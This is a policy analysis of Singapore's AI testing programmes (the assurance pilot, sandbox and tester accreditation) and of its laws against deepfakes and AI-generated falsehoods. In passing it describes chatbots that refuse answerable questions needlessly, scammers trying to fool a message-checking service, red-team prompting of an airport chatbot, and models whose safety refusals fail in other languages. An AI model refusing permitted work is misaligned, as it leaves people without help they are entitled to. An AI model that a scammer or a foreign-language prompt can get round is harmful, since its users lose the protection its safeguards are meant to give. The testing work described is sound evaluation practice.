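IMDA and the foundation announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms, and about half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. Under the ground rules in AI Verify Foundation (2025), the application had to be live or about to go live, the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or ran it, and the test had to cover the whole application. IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how companies test and "sought no access to the actual results", so the pilot's published findings are about methods.

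Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in a trial or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Only five served customers or the public. In 12 of the 17, a person checked or acted on the output, so the pilot provides less evidence about systems that act alone.

Each company chose to test the risks that mattered to it. Most worried about inaccurate or incomplete answers, and fewer about breaches of their industry's rules or harmful content. CheckMate, which runs a service for checking suspicious messages, feared that scammers would trick the service into calling a fraudulent message genuine. Standard Chartered, a bank that uses AI to draft emails to wealthy clients, measured how often the drafts invented or contradicted facts, and how similar the drafts were when staff repeated a request.

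The hardest part was getting realistic test data. Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or create it, because public benchmarks do not cover a bank's internal policies or a hospital's reports. Most tests used a few hundred cases, although two firms ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. A medium-sized company could manage that, provided its experts can spare the time to write and check the answers.

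The foundation drew four lessons: choose the risks that fit the use, expect to create test data, examine the steps inside the application, and use language models as graders only after people have checked the models' grading. The third and fourth matter because an overall score can hide a lot. For example, "faithfulness", a common measure, may record whether the source supports each statement or only whether the source contradicts none of them. An invented detail would fail the first version and pass the second.

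### A hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had built an application that reads reports on colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and on the tissue doctors remove. It summarizes the key facts and recommends when the patient should have the next colonoscopy, following American medical guidelines. The hospital already scored the summaries automatically with a well-known open-source measure, and it wanted to know whether automatic scoring was reliable enough to use the application widely without a person checking every case.

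AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a digital consulting company, tested an application that summarises medical reports. A hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports. For each one, its staff and medical experts recorded eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and the right recommendation. SoftServe then compared the application's facts and recommendations with these answers.

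It also turned the guidelines into ordinary computer code, so a program could work out which recommendation followed from a given set of facts. This avoided using one language model to mark another. Other rules checked for contradictions, such as a summary that reported no adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) but gave a size for the largest one. SoftServe planned to run the same consistency check on the experts' answers but did not do so during the pilot.

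The accuracy scores are confidential, but the two parties published some of what they learned. The application sometimes made the right recommendation from a wrong fact, because several findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendation would have missed these errors, which could give another patient the wrong date. Extracting the facts one at a time appeared to be significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once, which gave the hospital something specific to fix. SoftServe's test code also did not cover some unusual cases.

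The work took about 30 hours. SoftServe thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variety in real ones, and suggested about 1,000 for estimating accuracy in practice. If the application had made the right recommendation in 95 of the 100 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. With 950 right out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 93% to 96%. The study also concluded that a medical expert must stay involved, although the hospital had hoped to do without manual checks. A company interested only in publicity would probably have left out that conclusion.

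### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers passengers directly, so the airport used two testing firms. Prism Eval attacked the chatbot with thousands of prompts and mapped its replies across six kinds of harmful content. Guardrails AI looked for failures that could come up in ordinary use. It worked with the airport to invent passenger types, then used people and a language model to write many questions those passengers might ask, including unusual ones.

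Guardrails AI tested for invented answers, toxic content and needless refusals. The airport measured needless refusals as the share of refused questions that were within the chatbot's job and answerable from its documents. Without this measure, a chatbot could look very safe by refusing almost everything. The pilot report does not give the scores, so a passenger cannot tell from it how often the chatbot refuses needlessly.

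### The permanent sandbox

The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). A company applies, agrees commercial terms with a tester, which may include a fee, and has three months to finish the tests and produce a case study. IMDA said at the launch that it was working on partial funding for companies that test in Singapore.

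IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) repeats the pilot's rule on secrecy. Results stay between the company and its tester unless one of them asks to share them with IMDA or another regulator and that regulator agrees. Regulators may observe unless a participant objects. IMDA does not certify the application afterwards.

By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The foundation still showed these figures at the start of December. The total appears to include 17 cases from the pilot and 13 from the sandbox itself, since AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

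The 13 include a hiring agent, a legal search tool, a chatbot that offers children emotional support, and a system for detecting misinformation. Three of the companies had also been in the pilot: Changi General Hospital, the software firm Fourtitude and the technology services company NCS. They returned with different testers, which suggests they found the exercise useful.

Thirteen is still a small number, partly because IMDA accepts only applications that add something new to what it knows about testing. Another ordinary customer-service chatbot might not qualify. This rule makes sense for research, but it means that most companies cannot get tested in the sandbox.

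Other evidence of adoption is weaker. The AI Verify Foundation had 200 member organisations in 2025, according to its *What's next?*, but a company can join without testing anything. There appears to be no official figure for how many companies have run AI Verify or Project Moonshot on a product that customers use, and download counts would not show this either.

### Accrediting the testers

Several pilot participants asked for a way to tell good testers from bad ones. Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, and on 14 October the foundation accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot, and between them they tested 18 of the 30 applications in the compendium.

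AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five things it assesses:

| Area | What the firm must show |
|---|---|
| Technical ability | It can carry out the particular tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit |
| Good standing | A relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore |
| Finances | It can stay in business |
| Operations | It has the staff and capacity to do the work |
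| Business scope | The services it declares match what it can do |

Applying is free, and accreditation lasts 12 months. It covers only the kinds of test a firm has shown it can do, so a firm accredited to test chatbots by attacking them may not be accredited to test loan models. A separate body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, has run a programme for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 since February 2025.

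The foundation states that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". An assessment covers agreed risks at one point in time, and excludes later changes and faults that arise when the system connects to someone else's software. The buyer is responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

The published criteria do not require testers to be independent of their clients. The pilot required the tester to be a separate organisation, but a separate firm can still depend on the client for its next contract or sell it other services. PwC is an accredited tester, and IMDA's governance framework includes PwC's own use of AI agents as a case study. This does not show that PwC tests badly. Financial auditors face similar conflicts, and many countries restrict what else they may sell to the companies they audit. The foundation could add a similar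 rule when accreditations come up for renewal in October 2027.

### What an outsider can conclude

Prospective users who read a case study of a company's chatbot can learn a fair amount about how it was tested, but very little about the chatbot itself.

| Question | What the sandbox makes public |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | The testing firm; some companies that own the systems stay anonymous |
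| Which risks did it cover? | Yes, as chosen by the company |
| How did the tester check them? | An outline of the data, methods and graders |
| What counted as good enough? | IMDA asks for this, but the hospital's study gives no pass mark |
| How did the system score? | No |
| Did the company fix the faults? | IMDA does not ask for this |

Testing is reasonable evidence that a company took certain risks seriously enough to pay for outside help or spend its staff's time, but it doesn't show that the system is safe, or safer than a competitor's untested one. Careful companies are also more likely to volunteer, so the 30 applications are weak evidence about the rest of the market.

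Even published scores would be hard to compare. Pilot participants wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system, which implies that they could not yet count on this. Three of the pairs had trouble repeating their own results.

A business buyer can refuse to sign until it has seen the full report, the pass marks and the date of the test, and it can require another test after a major change. Accreditation gives the buyer some reason to believe that the tester was competent. Members of the public, such as patients and job applicants, have no such leverage, though they are the people a faulty system would hurt.

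### Reputation management or groundwork

Because the scores are secret, a company whose system did badly gets the same published case study as one whose system did well. This is the main reason to suspect that the programme works as reputation management. In its invitation, IMDA offers companies an "opportunity to showcase your effort", and the foundation's first promise to testers seeking accreditation is to "boost your credibility". Testers join partly to meet potential customers, so they have little reason to embarrass them.

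IMDA also has the job of promoting AI in Singapore, which adds to the suspicion. In the same week as the accreditation announcement, it issued a joint press release, *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026), which promoted the country as a leading AI hub and announced agreements with OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said the October measures were meant to help organisations adopt AI "with greater confidence", AsiaOne reported. But honest testing should sometimes lower confidence, and a programme that measures its success by adoption has little to gain from publicising those cases.

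The government replies that a testing market has to exist before anyone can regulate it. Officials have told companies to test, but many companies do not know who is qualified to do it, a gap The Edge Singapore described when the accreditation plan came out. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, argued in 2025 that the pilot and the starter kit create "a feedback loop between practice, tools, and policy" (quoted in Roy Choudhury, 2025, *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation*). The same work now contributes to a proposed international standard for testing generative AI.

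The pilot supports much of this. If Parliament had made testing compulsory in early 2025, most companies would have lacked suitable data, and two competent firms might have reached opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. Secrecy probably helped too, since few banks would have volunteered if their regulator or the newspapers could have seen a bad score.

But the reply does not justify keeping everything secret. IMDA could collect results without names and publish how many applications missed their own targets at first, by how much, and how many improved after repairs. This would give Parliament the evidence it needs to decide whether voluntary testing works, without exposing any company. The argument that the groundwork is missing also becomes weaker as the government lays it. By October 2026 Singapore had published testing methods for chatbots and agents and a list of qualified firms. That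 is enough to require outside tests for a few high-stakes uses, such as software that advises on patients' treatment.

ST Engineering, a Singapore engineering and defence group, also plans to open a centre in 2027 that will check the software in robots, drones and driverless taxis for hidden weaknesses, Chee reported. It can examine finished software without the source code, so it does not have to rely entirely on what a manufacturer discloses.

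### Testing the most capable models

The sandbox excludes the models that the applications are built on. Singapore relies on its AI Safety Institute and partners abroad to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The institute led a joint exercise with Japan and Britain to test whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

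The question matters in Singapore, which has four official languages, because a model's refusal of a request in English is weak evidence that it will refuse the same request in Tamil or Malay. The exercise was also meant to make the testing itself more consistent and trustworthy. The institutes also shared the work when they tested AI agents. Sharing lets a small institute draw on other countries' language skills and specialists, and makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad result as one government's mistake.

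Joint tests still need access to the models, and the developers decide who gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws across all the major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave the model to a limited group of firms and did not release it to the public. Singapore's cybersecurity agency responded by urging companies to install software updates and make their logins more secure.

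On 12 June IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft to "explore" ways of getting access to frontier models for safety and security testing. They will develop tests together, including tests of how safely models work across languages, and share research on agents. TechNode Global reports that they also plan a joint white paper on what governments and infrastructure operators need and what model providers should consider when granting access.

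The agreement does not give Singapore access to any unreleased model. Microsoft makes its own models, but Lee (2026) notes in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that it is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. IMDA pointed out that Microsoft's cloud service offers many models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. But those models are already on sale, and testers who want to find a dangerous ability before criminals do need to see a model before it goes on sale. Britain and the United States have similar agreements with Microsoft, so the terms do not suggest that Singapore got less from the company than others did.

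Singapore's larger deal with a frontier developer has different aims. According to MDDI, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million in May to applied AI, training and wider use of AI in Singapore. An investment of that size may give the government some influence when it asks for early access, but it also gives the government a reason not to press too hard.

For now, Singapore is preparing for AI models it may not be able to examine in advance. In October IMDA set up a taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI to strengthen defences against attacks that use AI. Its guidelines are due in the first half of 2027.

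## The laws Singapore uses against AI-generated content

AI Verify and the starter kits help companies that volunteer to test their own products, but they don't stop someone from using an AI tool to fake a video of a politician or a classmate. Singapore handles such videos through its laws on online content, which mostly apply regardless of how the content was made. Which law applies depends on whom the content shows or harms, and when it appears.

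| Content | Law | Main remedy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake of an election candidate, during the election | Parliamentary and Presidential Elections Acts, as amended in 2024 | Removal or blocking | Returning Officer |
| Material linked to a crime, such as stirring up racial hatred | Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 | Blocking | Police |
| Intimate images of a person or abusive images of a child, real or generated | Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 | Removal or blocking | Commissioner of Online Safety |
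| Other realistic fakes that distress the person they show | The same 2025 Act, but this part has not started | Removal or blocking | Commissioner of Online Safety |
| False claims that affect the public interest | POFMA | Correction | A minister |

Only POFMA relies mainly on corrections, and no POFMA order so far appears to have concerned AI-generated material.

### Fake candidates

The digital ministry (MDDI) introduced the election Bill on 9 September 2024. POFMA already let ministers act against individual falsehoods, but according to MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024), the government needed "targeted levers" against fakes that misrepresent candidates. The law took effect on 22 January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force*).

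Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) makes publishing such a fake an offence if six conditions hold:

- someone publishes it in Singapore during the election period, from the writ to the close of polls
- it is, or includes, online election advertising for that election
- the publisher knows this or ought reasonably to know it
- it shows a candidate, in sound or pictures, saying or doing something
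- the candidate did not say or do it, but some members of the public would probably believe the fake
- someone made it at least partly by generating or altering content digitally

"Election advertising" includes any online material that a person could reasonably take as intended to help or hurt a party or candidate, so an ordinary citizen's post can qualify. Fakes made without AI, such as by Photoshop, dubbing or splicing, also count, and flattering fakes are just as illegal as damaging ones. In one of the Bill's illustrations, an editor inserts a long pause between two sentences that the candidate actually spoke. In another, a candidate who said "I had a lot of fun today" at a kindergarten appears to say it outside a casino. The edited Jakarta speech that worried the select committee in 2018 was a fake of this kind.

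The ban covers only people who have paid their election deposit and agreed to let officials publish their names. Chelvan and Chan (2025), in *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*, reported that the Elections Department would update the list of names daily. A fake of a retired prime minister endorsing a party, or of an official announcing the wrong closing time for the polls, would fall outside the ban, so the government would have to use POFMA or another law against it.

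Candidates can ask the Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, to act against a fake. The Returning Officer can then order the publisher, a social media service or an internet provider to remove the content or block it for users in Singapore. Publishing a fake carries a fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. Individuals face the same maximum penalties for ignoring an order without a reasonable excuse, and a social media service can be fined up to S$1 million.

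This process depends heavily on the candidate's word, and a candidate who said something embarrassing on a genuine recording has a motive to call it fake. Lying in a request is therefore an "illegal practice", for which the candidate can be fined or lose the seat. That is a strong deterrent, but the punishment would probably come after people had voted without access to the recording.

Unlike POFMA, the Bill exempts private or domestic messages between individuals. It also exempts news published by an "authorised news agency". Publishers have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the candidate never said or did the thing shown. This does not protect an independent fact-checker who knowingly reposts a fake to expose it. Unless the regulations exempt such posts, a small website may have to describe the fake without showing it, though an authorised broadcaster could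 play the clip.

The Bill does not require labels on AI-generated election material. But the offence depends on people believing the fake, so a prominent label that stays on the clip might take it outside the ban, though the Bill does not settle this.

### The May 2025 election

The first general election under the ban ran from the writ on 15 April 2025 to 3 May. On 25 April, the government announced that IMDA, acting as Assistant Returning Officer, had ordered Meta to block users in Singapore from seeing several Facebook posts.

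MHA (2025) identified three people behind the posts. The national treasurer of the Malaysian Islamist party PAS had expressed support for a candidate. Zulfikar bin Mohamad Shariff, an Australian who had given up his Singapore citizenship, had accused several Malay-Muslim MPs of failing to represent their community. Singapore had once detained him for promoting terrorism. A PAS youth leader had reposted Zulfikar's message. Two of them denied the accusations against them, according to 2LT's *Singapore orders foreigners' Facebook posts blocked before elections* (2025).

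The ministry relied on a separate ban on election advertising by foreigners, which Singapore had introduced in 2023, and did not describe any of the posts as fabricated. The deepfake Bill had made these orders possible, because a less noticed clause let the Returning Officer enforce that ban with the same kind of direction available against deepfakes. The first publicly known orders to use the Bill's new powers therefore removed opinions posted by the people who held them.

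The Returning Officer does not appear to have announced any order under the deepfake ban itself. Teo said afterwards that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister*. She also thought the nine-day campaign had increased the risk. One election is not enough to tell whether the ban deterred people or few people wanted to make deepfakes of candidates anyway.

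### Posts that stir up racial hostility

The Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 lets the police act against online content linked to crimes. In June 2026 they ordered YouTube, Facebook and X to take all reasonable steps to block 14 posts for users in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) described posts suggesting that Indians were overrunning the country. Some compared the growing number of Indians to a "concentration of curry", and some used footage of crowds in Little India, probably filmed on migrant workers' day off, as evidence of overcrowding. The ministry judged that the posts probably broke section 298A of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly promote hatred between racial groups.

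The government had not established who was behind the posts. In June the ministry said the material had probably come from a platform based in China and that it had seen "deliberate efforts" to spread more of it in Singapore. On 7 July Goh Pei Ming, the minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament there was no evidence that any particular government or organisation had coordinated a campaign, according to MHA's *Investigation findings on social media posts targeting Singapore's Indian community* (2026). In the same reply he said "AI-enabled and inauthentic content" had been increasing on a range of topics. Neither he nor the ministry, in its June statement, said that the 14 posts were AI-generated.

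A minister could have answered the footage in the blocked posts with a correction under POFMA. But some of the narratives on the ministry's list were opinions outside POFMA's scope, such as the view that Singapore's multiracial policy is a façade meant to appeal to Western values. The police could still block them because the Penal Code test is whether a post promotes hatred, which an opinion can do as easily as a false statement. This risks removing hostile but arguable views of government policy along with the slurs around them.

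MPs also asked whether Singapore's laws against foreign influence were too reactive. *More fake content, including AI-generated material, has entered online space here* (Hamzah, 2026) reports that Goh replied that the authorities had several options, including "going upstream". The government has since placed more duties on platforms. A code for social media services under the Online Criminal Harms Act took effect on 31 July 2026. *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026) reports that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must check advertisers against government-issued records by 31 January 2027. They must also block advertisements from unlicensed financial firms, and a platform that fails to comply can be fined up to S$1 million. These checks should help against scams that use deepfakes in paid advertisements, because a platform can find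 out who bought an advertisement without detecting that the video is fake, but they do little about fakes spread through ordinary posts.

### Private victims and the Online Safety Commission

Most people who appear in deepfakes are not politicians. In November 2024, student-athletes at the Singapore Sports School made and circulated fake nude photos of other students. AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) describes a content creator who had spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos of a stranger kissing and groping her. Her harasser lived abroad, so an order to the platform was more likely to work than an order to him.

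Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act in November 2025, and the Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026 with a staff of 40 to handle victims' reports. According to a news report carried by Singapore Law Watch, platforms had previously taken four days or more to respond to victims. The commission acts only on reports. Victims of harassment or stalking must first complain to the platform and wait 24 hours, but victims of doxxing (publishing someone's identifying details to harm them), intimate image abuse or child abuse can go straight to the commission.

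The commission handles these five harms so far. The definitions of intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse cover generated images as well as real ones, so they now include fake nudes like those at the Sports School. The Act also has a category for deepfakes, which the government calls "inauthentic material abuse". *Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam* (Rahayu, 2025) defines it as sharing an image, video or sound clip that gives a false but believable picture of what the victim said or did, and that is likely to cause distress because it is false or misleading.

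That category was one of eight left to a later phase, which does not seem to have started. In mid-October 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months* (Zachariah, 2026) still listed only the original five harms as reportable. A worker whose colleague fakes a recording of her insulting customers can therefore get help from the commission only if the recording also fits one of those five, such as harassment.

The Act gives the commissioner several kinds of order.

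| Recipient | What the commissioner can order |
|---|---|
| The person who posted the material | Take it down in Singapore; stop doing similar things |
| The administrator of a group or page | Remove material or close the page; shut out an account; post a notice about past harms on the page |
| Any platform | Block material or accounts for users in Singapore |
| Six listed services (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X, TikTok and HardwareZone's forums) | Also block identical copies and new accounts, and make related posts less visible |
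| Internet providers and app stores | Block a site or remove an app after its operator disobeys an order |

Individuals who ignore an order can be fined up to S$20,000, imprisoned for up to 12 months, or both, and companies can be fined up to S$500,000. Daily fines can follow if the offence continues after conviction.

The Act also provides for a right of reply, which requires the poster, administrator or platform to publish the victim's answer. The commissioner cannot yet order one, because a Ministry of Law annex on the commission's powers limits the right to false material, statements harmful to reputation and online campaigns that provoke disproportionate attacks on someone, and the Act does not yet cover any of these harms. Rahayu told Parliament that victims of the first two will generally be able to seek only a reply. Once the whole Act is in force, someone who writes a false accusation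 about a neighbour can normally be ordered only to publish the neighbour's answer, while someone who fakes a video of the neighbour confessing to the same thing can be ordered to take it down.

The outcome depends heavily on how the commission classifies a post. On 28 July 2026 it received a complaint about a TikTok post claiming that a fitness instructor was involved in the resignation of Faishal Ibrahim, a former acting minister. By the next morning it had ordered the post's removal (Koh, 2026, *Online safety watchdog orders removal of TikTok post linking woman to Faishal*). The provisions on false material had not yet taken effect, so the commission must have relied on one of the five harms in force. If it had treated the post as false material, the usual remedy would have been a reply. Removal was probably kinder to the woman, who did not hold public office, but the post also made a claim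 about why a minister had left the government.

The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment. Platforms resolved more than 90% of the reports the commission referred to them, according to *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* (Sardar, 2026). Neither figure shows how many reports involved AI, although the commissioner, Francis Ng, has spoken publicly about a case of sexual blackmail involving AI.

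Victims can also sue for compensation, which removing an image does not provide. A court must award at least S$5,000 for each image or recording in a successful claim over intimate image abuse or child abuse, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026). The commission can help identify an anonymous abuser whom a victim intends to sue.

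### The videos of the prime minister

The government has passed up at least one clear opportunity to use POFMA against AI-generated content. From 17 January 2026, YouTube accounts published many AI-generated videos with invented claims about Singapore, including that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's resignation was "a foregone conclusion". On 5 March the opposition MP Fadli Fawzi asked why ministers had not issued a correction direction (MDDI, 2026). The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026) reported that Teo, in reply, cited YouTube's own removal of most of the accounts.

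It made sense not to order notices on videos that were already gone, but ministers could still have used a targeted correction direction to YouTube to try to reach people who had watched them. They also relied on the platform's own judgment, an approach the select committee had considered inadequate in 2018. The platform removed most of the accounts, but another company might not have.

Sylvia Lim of the Workers' Party asked whether the government tests such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are so obviously fabricated that POFMA directions are unnecessary. Leaving obvious fakes alone has a weakness, since a video that looks absurd to a minister's staff may convince an elderly viewer. The ministry's reply, published by MDDI, began by restating the Act's usual test. In answer to another MP, the ministry said in *Threat assessment of coordinated deepfake or synthetic media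 campaigns that target Singapore* that POFMA lets the government correct AI-generated falsehoods. Ministers have apparently not found a case that they thought needed this power.

### Labels and provenance

Singapore does not appear to have a general rule requiring people or platforms to label AI-generated content. The 2024 edition of the Model AI Governance Framework recommends watermarks and signed records of a file's origin, but it is voluntary. When the ministry introduced the election Bill that September, it also announced a code of practice that would require certain social media services to prevent and counter the abuse of digitally manipulated content. IMDA was to work out the details with the companies over the following months.

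More than two years later, the code does not seem to have appeared. When the government announced the Online Safety Commission in June 2026, its list of IMDA's recent online safety work included a code for app stores but not this one. The gap matters because the election ban applies only to candidates and only for a few weeks, while the code was meant to apply all year round.

The labels that Singapore has introduced would not tell a viewer that a video is fake. In July 2026 Teo launched guidelines that encourage chatbot providers to publish an "info card", which explains what a chatbot can do, how it uses data and where to report problems, but does not mark what the chatbot produces. Google, Meta, DBS and Singapore Airlines were among the companies that intended to use the guidelines as a reference, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language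 "info cards"* (2026). The notice that the Online Safety Commission can require on a group's page records past harms there. Election advertisements must name the people who published them, with an exception for citizens' unpaid posts.

### Why the government prefers removal, and the objections

Outside POFMA, Singapore has mostly chosen to remove or block such content. The evidence is stronger for foreign content, where the 2025 and 2026 orders are public, than for AI-generated content, where it rests mainly on how Parliament wrote the laws. Singapore does not remove posts just because they come from abroad. Foreign publishers such as Bloomberg and East Asia Forum first received correction directions, while the government blocked foreigners' posts that took sides in an election or stirred up racial hostility.

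The government's reasons vary with the law. For elections, the ministry argued that voters must be able to choose on the basis of facts. After the June 2026 order, the home affairs ministry said that attacks on a community were "doubly unacceptable" when they came from a foreign source. For private victims, Rahayu cited a survey by the charity SG Her Empowerment, in which most respondents preferred quick and permanent removal to legal action. The case for protecting private victims is the most convincing, because a person whose face appears in a fake sex video suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake.

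The free-speech objections are mainly about proof and who decides. The commissioner needs only "reason to suspect" that a harm has occurred, a standard modelled on police powers and the Online Criminal Harms Act. The government considered requiring "reasonable grounds to believe" but rejected it as too slow. The Workers' Party wanted to support the 2025 Bill but had reservations, which Low (2025) set out in Parliament in *Speech by Andre Low On Evidence, fairness, and judicial oversight*. In *Speech by Pritam Singh On OSRA*, Singh (2025) backed his party's amendments partly because they would "better calibrate the significant powers" of the commission. The party voiced support for the Online Criminal Harms Bill, although Singh insisted in *On the Online Criminal Harms Bill* that the government must justify each law on its own merits.

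The government replies that the commissioner needs to act quickly and that decisions can be reviewed afterward. A victim, or the person whose post the commissioner removed, has 14 days to ask for reconsideration. Either can then pay S$200 to appeal to a panel independent of the commission, and can seek judicial review after that. The panel considers whether a harm occurred and whether the decision was proportionate, which is more than a judge can do in a POFMA appeal. The commissioner can also consider whether a post was fair comment. But the digital minister appoints both the commissioner and the panel, and a post about a current event may have lost most of its value by the time an appeal succeeds.

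Removal also makes the government's decisions harder to check. A post corrected under POFMA usually stays up, but Singaporeans who want to judge whether the 14 posts deserved blocking have to rely mostly on the home affairs ministry's summary. Rahayu said the commissioner will "consider" publishing regular reports with total caseloads and anonymised information. No one could reasonably publish more than that about intimate images, but the police could also let independent researchers see the political and racial content they have blocked.

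## Would a correction order work on AI-generated content?

No minister appears to have used POFMA against AI-generated content, and no Singapore court has decided how the Act applies to it. The three cases below are hypothetical, and the conclusions about them are inferences from the wording of the Act and its regulations. All three involve the same false claim, that Singapore's public hospitals will turn away emergency patients who have not booked. In the first, a well-known blogger posts a deepfake of the health minister announcing this. In the second, somebody uses a language model to reword the claim and posts the versions from a thousand accounts. In the third, a chatbot makes the claim in a reply to one user.

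| Question | Deepfake by a blogger | A thousand accounts | One chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a statement of fact? | Yes, if a reasonable viewer would take it as real | Yes, in each post | Probably |
| Who communicated it? | The blogger | The account holders and whoever runs the accounts | Probably the chatbot's provider |
| Whom can a minister order to act? | The blogger and the platform | The operator, if known, and the platforms | Probably the provider |
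| Where does the notice go? | Beside the video, and to people who have seen it | Beside each post that officials have found | In the conversation, or beside similar answers |
| Does it arrive in time? | Sometimes | Rarely | Almost never |

### A deepfake from a known person

The Act suits this case because it counts moving images and sound as statements. LawNet's *Can Singapore's POFMA Apply to Deepfakes?* points out that the Act never mentions deepfakes. The clip makes two statements, that the minister said these words and that hospitals will turn people away. The blogger communicated both by posting it. A minister could order a notice beside the video and have the platform send a notice to people who had already watched it.

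Officials can make a large platform put notices on "identical copies" of the video, but a version that another user has cropped or subtitled is arguably not identical. They would then have to name the new version in another order. POFMA orders tend to come a day or more after the post, so copies would often be spreading before the order arrived.

Under the Act, a minister also makes the first decision about whether the clip is fake, and that minister may be the person shown in it. If the clip were genuine, a notice calling it false would stay in force until the minister withdrew the order or a court set it aside.

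### One claim from a thousand accounts

If investigators can identify the person behind the accounts, a single order may be enough. Under the law, a person who causes a statement to be communicated also counts as communicating it. A correction direction can cover every "substantially similar" statement that the same person communicates, so rewording does not help them.

An operator who goes to this much trouble will probably stay hidden. Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Regulations 2019* (2019) let the POFMA Office deliver an order by messaging an account or, if it cannot find the person, by publishing a notice in the official gazette. Someone running fake accounts from abroad can ignore both the message and the notice.

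The orders would then have to go to the platforms, for which the law's wording is much narrower. A platform's extra duty covers only identical copies, and a language model can write a thousand different versions. Each order must also say where the material is, so officials would have to find and list the posts. They can do this for dozens of posts, as they did in October 2024, when the home affairs minister's orders to Meta covered 40. With a thousand, the operator could post replacements before officials finished the list.

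Two of the Act's less familiar powers suit AI-generated content better. An account restriction direction names accounts, so the wording of the posts does not matter. But officials must explain why they think each account is fake or automated, which is slow to establish from outside the platform, and ministers have never used the power. A general correction direction does not require officials to find individual posts, because platforms show the correction to everyone. It also tells some people about a rumour they had not heard, but that is justified when sick people might otherwise stay at home.

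The Act also allows codes of practice that require large platforms to look for coordinated fake accounts. The platforms can see sign-up details and posting patterns, but this approach relies on their judgment about which accounts are fake.

### A chatbot's answer to one person

A statement counts as communicated in Singapore once one user there can see it, so a chatbot's private answer qualifies. A plain answer to a factual question also looks like a statement of fact, although a provider might argue that a reasonable person would read it differently after a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. It is harder to decide who communicated the statement.

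The Act, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, exempts anyone who merely provides an "internet intermediary service", meaning a service that lets users reach material "originating from third parties", transmits such material, or displays search results. Its examples include social networks, search engines and messaging services. A chatbot's answer fits this definition poorly because the provider's own model composed it. The better reading is that the answer originates with the provider, which can therefore receive a correction direction just as a newspaper can.

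A provider could reply that its model only recombines what other people have written. This argument is strongest when the chatbot searches the web and repeats a false sentence from a news site, since that sentence came from a third party. It is weak when no source contains the claim. A single answer may include both kinds of claim, and the Act has no rule for separating them.

Legal writing on the point is sparse, but an Indian court has considered a similar question. According to Prime Legal's *Denying Safe Harbor* (2026), the Calcutta High Court took the preliminary view that ChatGPT is an "originator" of content under India's information technology law and cannot claim to be a passive intermediary. The statute is different and the ruling was interim, so a Singapore judge could give it little weight. LIDC (2025), an international association of competition lawyers, noted that other Singapore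 laws, including the Protection from Harassment Act, use the same definition as POFMA, so a Singapore ruling would have consequences beyond POFMA.

Many chatbots involve two companies, such as a clinic that runs the chatbot and a developer that rents it the model. The clinic shows patients the answers, and the developer might claim a separate exemption for "computing resource" services such as cloud computing, so a minister would probably find it easier to order the clinic to act.

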